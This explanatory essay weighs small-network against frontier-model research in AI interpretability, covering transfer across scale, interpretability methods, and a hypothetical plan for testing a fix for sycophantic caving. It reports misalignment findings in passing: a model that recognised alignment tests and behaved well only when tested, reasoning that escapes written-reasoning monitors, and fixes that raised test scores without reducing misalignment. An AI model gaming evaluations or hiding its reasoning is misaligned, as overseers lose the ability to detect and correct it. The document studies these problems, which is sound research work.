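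Selective publication probably makes this record look better than it should. Before DataDecide, researchers who had chosen data using small models usually checked the choice by training one large model on that data and seeing that it did well. They did not train a large model on the rejected data, so they could not have discovered that they had chosen wrongly. Developers also have little reason to publish a failed large run, and a list of models trained with Muon leaves out any developer who tried it and went back to AdamW. Some bias runs in the other direction, because a surprising reversal is easier to publish than another small-scale result that held at large scale.

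Magnusson and colleagues trained their largest models on all 25 datasets, regardless of how the small models had performed, so they also had results for datasets that small-scale tests would have ruled out. The whole project took about 820,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips, for models with at most a billion parameters. Doing the same with frontier models would cost far too much, so evidence about rejected options will probably remain scarce at that size.

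## Choosing between small networks and frontier models

Researchers must choose what to study before they know which results will carry over. Past measurements of transfer help, but they cover only findings that someone thought to check. In 2025 and 2026, several groups publicly debated whether to spend research time on small networks or frontier models.

### Starting small

Reviewers often ask for proof that a result on a small network applies to large language models. The April 2026 essay *The Pea the Mouse and the LLM* defends work on small networks with a story about the cancer researcher Judah Folkman, who had found two drugs that cured cancer in mice by stopping tumours from growing new blood vessels. When a reporter asked what this meant for cancer research, Folkman answered that if you happen to be a mouse with cancer, "we can probably cure you". The essay praises him for claiming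 exactly as much as he had shown, and suggests an equivalent claim for deep learning, that researchers can probably understand a small network that computes logical formulas.

The argument is that researchers know the right answer to a small task. They can therefore check whether a network found the natural structure of the task or a shortcut, and whether it finds the same method each time they train it. The essay concedes that some behaviour appears only in large models. Its aim is to learn what understanding a network involves, and then to ask which principles survive at larger sizes. (LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the post as AI-assisted writing, which is no objection to the argument.)

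Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, makes a more demanding case on behalf of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Those in one family find the position of the second-largest number in a list. With d hidden units and a list of n numbers, such a network has

d + d² + nd

parameters, so 16 units and ten numbers make 432. Hilton and his colleagues more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters. They have worked hard on the one with 432 and still don't fully understand it. Hilton thinks the field has neglected slightly complex networks in favour of partly understanding enormous ones, and that researchers will probably need to find a few hundred parameters easy before they can fully understand billions.

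For Hilton, an explanation is an estimate of the network's performance derived from its weights rather than from examples. The alternative is to run the network on N random inputs and count the mistakes. If the network is right with probability p, the accuracy measured this way has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/N), or about 0.2 percentage points when p is 95% and N is 10,000. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough if an estimate from the weights of the 432-parameter network were as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. Such an estimate could be useful because sampling is poor at finding rare events. Ten thousand samples would miss a one-in-a-million failure about 99% of the time.

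AlgZoo can also be used to argue against starting with small networks. If several researchers can't explain a network with 432 parameters, a complete explanation of a frontier model may come too late to be useful. Hilton partly anticipates this argument, since he hopes the collection will help the field see how big the challenge is.

### Working on the newest models

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up on complete explanations, for reasons set out in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Neel Nanda was also the first author of the study that dissected the network for adding modulo 113. The team now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. It measures progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's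 models that track the larger goal. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI is only two to five years away.

The post's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a pair of prompts, found a direction associated with being tested, and subtracted it, which raised the rate to about 8%. Researchers had seen only minor hints of test recognition in any model before 2025, so a group working only on small networks would have had nothing to study. The subtraction could have caused some of the misbehaviour if the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment, but the DeepMind team doubts that it did.

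The team also regrets how it spent much of 2024. It was working on sparse autoencoders, additional networks meant to express a model's activations as a combination of a few understandable concepts, and it judged them mainly by how accurately they reproduced the activations. It learned more by using them for specific tasks. For instance, the team had predicted that classifiers built on them would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

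Nanda, Engels and colleagues leave toy models, tiny language models and constructed model organisms off their list of good places to begin exploring, because a researcher can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. They accept that projects in these settings can be great, but they want a more convincing link to the final goal. They still recommend some work on model organisms. For example, they consider it a good proxy task to train a hidden goal into a model and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it. They are less enthusiastic about building an all-purpose stand-in for a misaligned future model.

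Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks' mechanisms and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does basic research on how models think and generalise. Some of Lindsey's reasons concern problems created by the newest models. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor the written reasoning may miss more.

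Teams that study small networks and teams that study frontier models both have to extrapolate. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.5 as one of the best available proxies for the more capable models they worry about. A company deciding whether to release a frontier model can study that model directly, but anyone who wants to know about its successor can only use it as a stand-in.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that this kind of planning steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if every method must beat simpler ones on a metric, researchers will keep whichever method scores best, whether or not it helps them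 understand anything.

### What happened to Folkman's drugs

Newton, Darwin, Mendel and Folkman all succeeded, so we can't tell from their examples how often a research strategy works. Most treatments that work in mice never reach patients, and few people tell stories about those failures.

Folkman's own case is less of a success than the essay implies. Neither of his two drugs, angiostatin and endostatin, became a standard treatment in the United States or Europe, though China approved a modified endostatin in 2005. In an American trial of endostatin in 42 patients with neuroendocrine tumours, no tumour shrank enough to count as a response. Most of the drugs doctors now use against tumours' blood vessels block a different signal, VEGF. When researchers added the first of these, bevacizumab, to chemotherapy for advanced bowel cancer, median survival rose from 15.6 to 20.3 months. Folkman's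 account of how tumours grow held true in people, but his own drugs mostly failed, and the later ones have usually given patients extra months rather than cures.

After his work on peas, Mendel crossed hawkweeds and saw the reverse pattern. The first generation of hybrids varied, and their offspring bred true. Mendel did not know that hawkweeds often make seeds without fertilisation. If he had started with them, he would probably not have found his laws.

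These failures remove a reason for confidence in the essay's central claim, that small networks can teach researchers how to understand networks at all, but they don't refute it. Comparing the two strategies properly would require knowing what share of small-network projects succeeded and what share of frontier projects did, and nobody has either figure.

The essay also calls mice indispensable because they make controlled experiments possible. This is a weaker reason to use small networks in deep learning, because people with access can experiment on the frontier model itself, as Lindsey's team did, though doing so costs much more.

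### Four kinds of claim

Researchers who favor small networks and those who favor frontier models are often defending different claims. A result from a small network may concern whether an effect can occur, how it occurs, how large it is, or whether a fix will work. Each kind of claim needs different evidence before anyone extends it to a frontier model.

One clear case in a small network is enough to prove that something can happen there and to justify looking for it in a frontier model. Finding out whether it also happens in the frontier model takes a test on that model, which usually requires few resources. Failing to find something in a small network is much weaker evidence. Ising's one-dimensional chain never becomes a magnet, but the same model in two or three dimensions does. Monkeys given the antibody TGN1412 did not have the reaction that put six human volunteers in hospital. Anyone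 who infers from a small network that a frontier model lacks a behaviour needs a reason to think the small network had everything required to produce it.

A claim about how something happens needs a comparison of the small network and the frontier model at the steps where they are most likely to differ, like the one toxicologists made with aflatoxin. It also needs an experiment that could rule out other explanations. This experiment is especially important when the claim relies on interpretability methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of these methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to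 human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. A researcher can guard against a similar mistake by running the same method on an untrained network of the same design.

A proposed mechanism can also be wrong because the network it was inferred from was unusual. Many researchers have believed in superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same ones. Some of the best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who helped find that evidence, argued that he and his colleagues had misread it. They had published one circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and he never saw another. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary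 improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. He found similar results in versions of the network that differed 300-fold in size, and he thinks most neurons in large language models are understandable too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such methods work on those companies' unpublished designs. If Cammarata is right, InceptionV1 misled people because of its design, and researchers who varied only its size would not have noticed.

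To claim how large an effect will be in a frontier model, researchers need either measurements from networks of several sizes, with the settings tuned for each, or a theory of how the effect changes with size. Experiments in mice correctly indicated that ipilimumab would shrink tumours, but not how rarely it would do so in patients. Even a curve that fits small networks well becomes less certain the further it is extrapolated, so a developer who needs an exact number has to measure it in the frontier model.

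A fix needs a trial in the frontier model, on tests that nobody used while developing it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives an idea of what can go wrong otherwise. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher, much as people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

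(result with the weak teacher − teacher's own result) / (result with correct answers − teacher's own result)

A method's score is the fraction it closes of the performance gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% and the strong model gets 80%, a method that reaches 64.6% scores 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% scores 0.97. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. The copies of Claude scored 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But these experiments used small models, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

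A fix can also improve the test score without solving the problem. When researchers at Anthropic trained a model on material close to one misalignment test, its score on that test improved, but separate audits found no less misalignment. The researchers consider such fixes risky because they make misalignment harder to detect. Anthropic's later *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* judged methods on tests that Claude had not seen during its search, and excluded methods that damaged the models' general abilities.

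### A plan for testing one fix

In an invented example, a team finds that a network with 0.5 billion parameters answers factual questions correctly but often caves, meaning that it abandons its answer when the user objects. The team proposes to train the network, before it learns to act as an assistant, on documents that explain why an assistant should keep an answer it has good reason to believe.

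Earlier results with this kind of training are mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced misalignment in models acting as agents by training them on documents about a developer's specification for its model's behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that such training made a difference on tests close to the documents but less of a difference on less similar tests, where additional reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) mattered more than the documents.

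The team first asks the frontier model 2,000 questions and objects to its correct answers. If the model abandons a correct answer, the team has shown that this can happen without having to extrapolate from small networks. If the model never does, the team checks whether it detected that it was being tested. If it didn't detect the test, the project can end there.

The team then studies how caving happens. It suspects that the network still represents the right answer after the objection but overrides it, though the objection may instead erase the answer. To test this, the team trains a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the activations of networks that have just caved. If the classifier works on new questions, and the same procedure fails on an untrained network, the first explanation becomes more likely. The team repeats the test in a second family of models, because models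 in the same family may share a quirk, and in the frontier model if its owner allows.

To measure the benefit, the team trains models of three sizes with and without the documents and adjusts the amount of document training for each.

| Parameters | Caves without the fix | Caves with the fix | Share of caving removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40% | 8% | 80% |
| 2 billion | 36% | 9% | 75% |
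| 8 billion | 30% | 9% | 70% |
| 32 billion | not yet measured | not yet measured | 65% predicted |

The share removed falls by five points with each fourfold increase in size, so the team predicts 65% at 32 billion parameters and publishes the prediction before training that model. With 2,000 questions per model, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 56% to 74%. At about 2 trillion parameters, three more fourfold increases away, the same trend gives 50%, with a range of roughly 35% to 65% even if it stays linear.

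The team also publishes the results that would end the extrapolation:

- The fix removes less than 56% of caving at 32 billion parameters, even after one more round of tuning on separate questions. The extra round is there because the method may be sound and only the dose wrong.
- Quadrupling the reinforcement learning at 8 billion parameters cuts the benefit by more than half. Developers of frontier models use far more of it than the team can afford, so it could matter more than size, as the number of dimensions did for Ising.
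- Models with the fix reject valid corrections more than two percentage points more often. A stubborn model could be worse than one that caves.
- The fix does nothing in kinds of conversation that the documents did not cover.

A result above 74% would be welcome, but it would also mean that the team had misjudged how the benefit depends on size.

If the fix passes at 32 billion parameters, the team has a good argument for trying it in the frontier model. The developer would train versions with and without the documents and compare them on new tests. If the fix worked there too, that would support using it against caving in similar conversations, much as regulators accept an organ chip for a stated purpose.

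This fix is worth testing at intermediate sizes because it requires training. If the team had instead found a direction to subtract from the activations, anyone with access to the frontier model could and should try it there almost immediately.

### A target that changes every few months

Folkman proposed in 1971 that tumours depend on new blood vessels, and bevacizumab, a drug that blocks their growth, won US approval 33 years later, in 2004. In a deep learning project that took a tenth as long, developers would replace the frontier model several times before the project finished.

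This is a reason to work quickly, but it doesn't clearly favour frontier models, because a detailed study of one can go out of date just as fast. Sometimes it is best to wait. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of detecting deception in future models that reason in vectors instead of words. They consider the problem extremely important, but know too little about what such models will be like to study it productively now.

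Slow work can still pay off if its subject lasts. For people who expect future AI to be very different, the DeepMind team suggests topics that have stayed relevant for years and across network designs, such as superposition. Ten months later, Cammarata argued that researchers had mostly misunderstood superposition. But a topic can also stay popular for years because nobody has checked it on newer networks.

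Methods may remain useful longer than findings about a particular model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think that when a model is very different from future systems, most insights about it are not directly useful, and the main benefit of studying it is learning which methods work. This is a good reason to use small networks, where researchers can compare a method's result with a known answer.

Small-network research may also stop being slow now that AI systems can run much of it. But faster searches produce more false leads. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 fixes, of which 20 would work in a frontier model. If 80% of those 20 and 10% of the rest pass tests on small networks, 16 good fixes and 98 bad ones will pass. Developers would have to run 114 frontier trials to find the 16 that work, unless tests at intermediate sizes eliminated most of the bad ones first.
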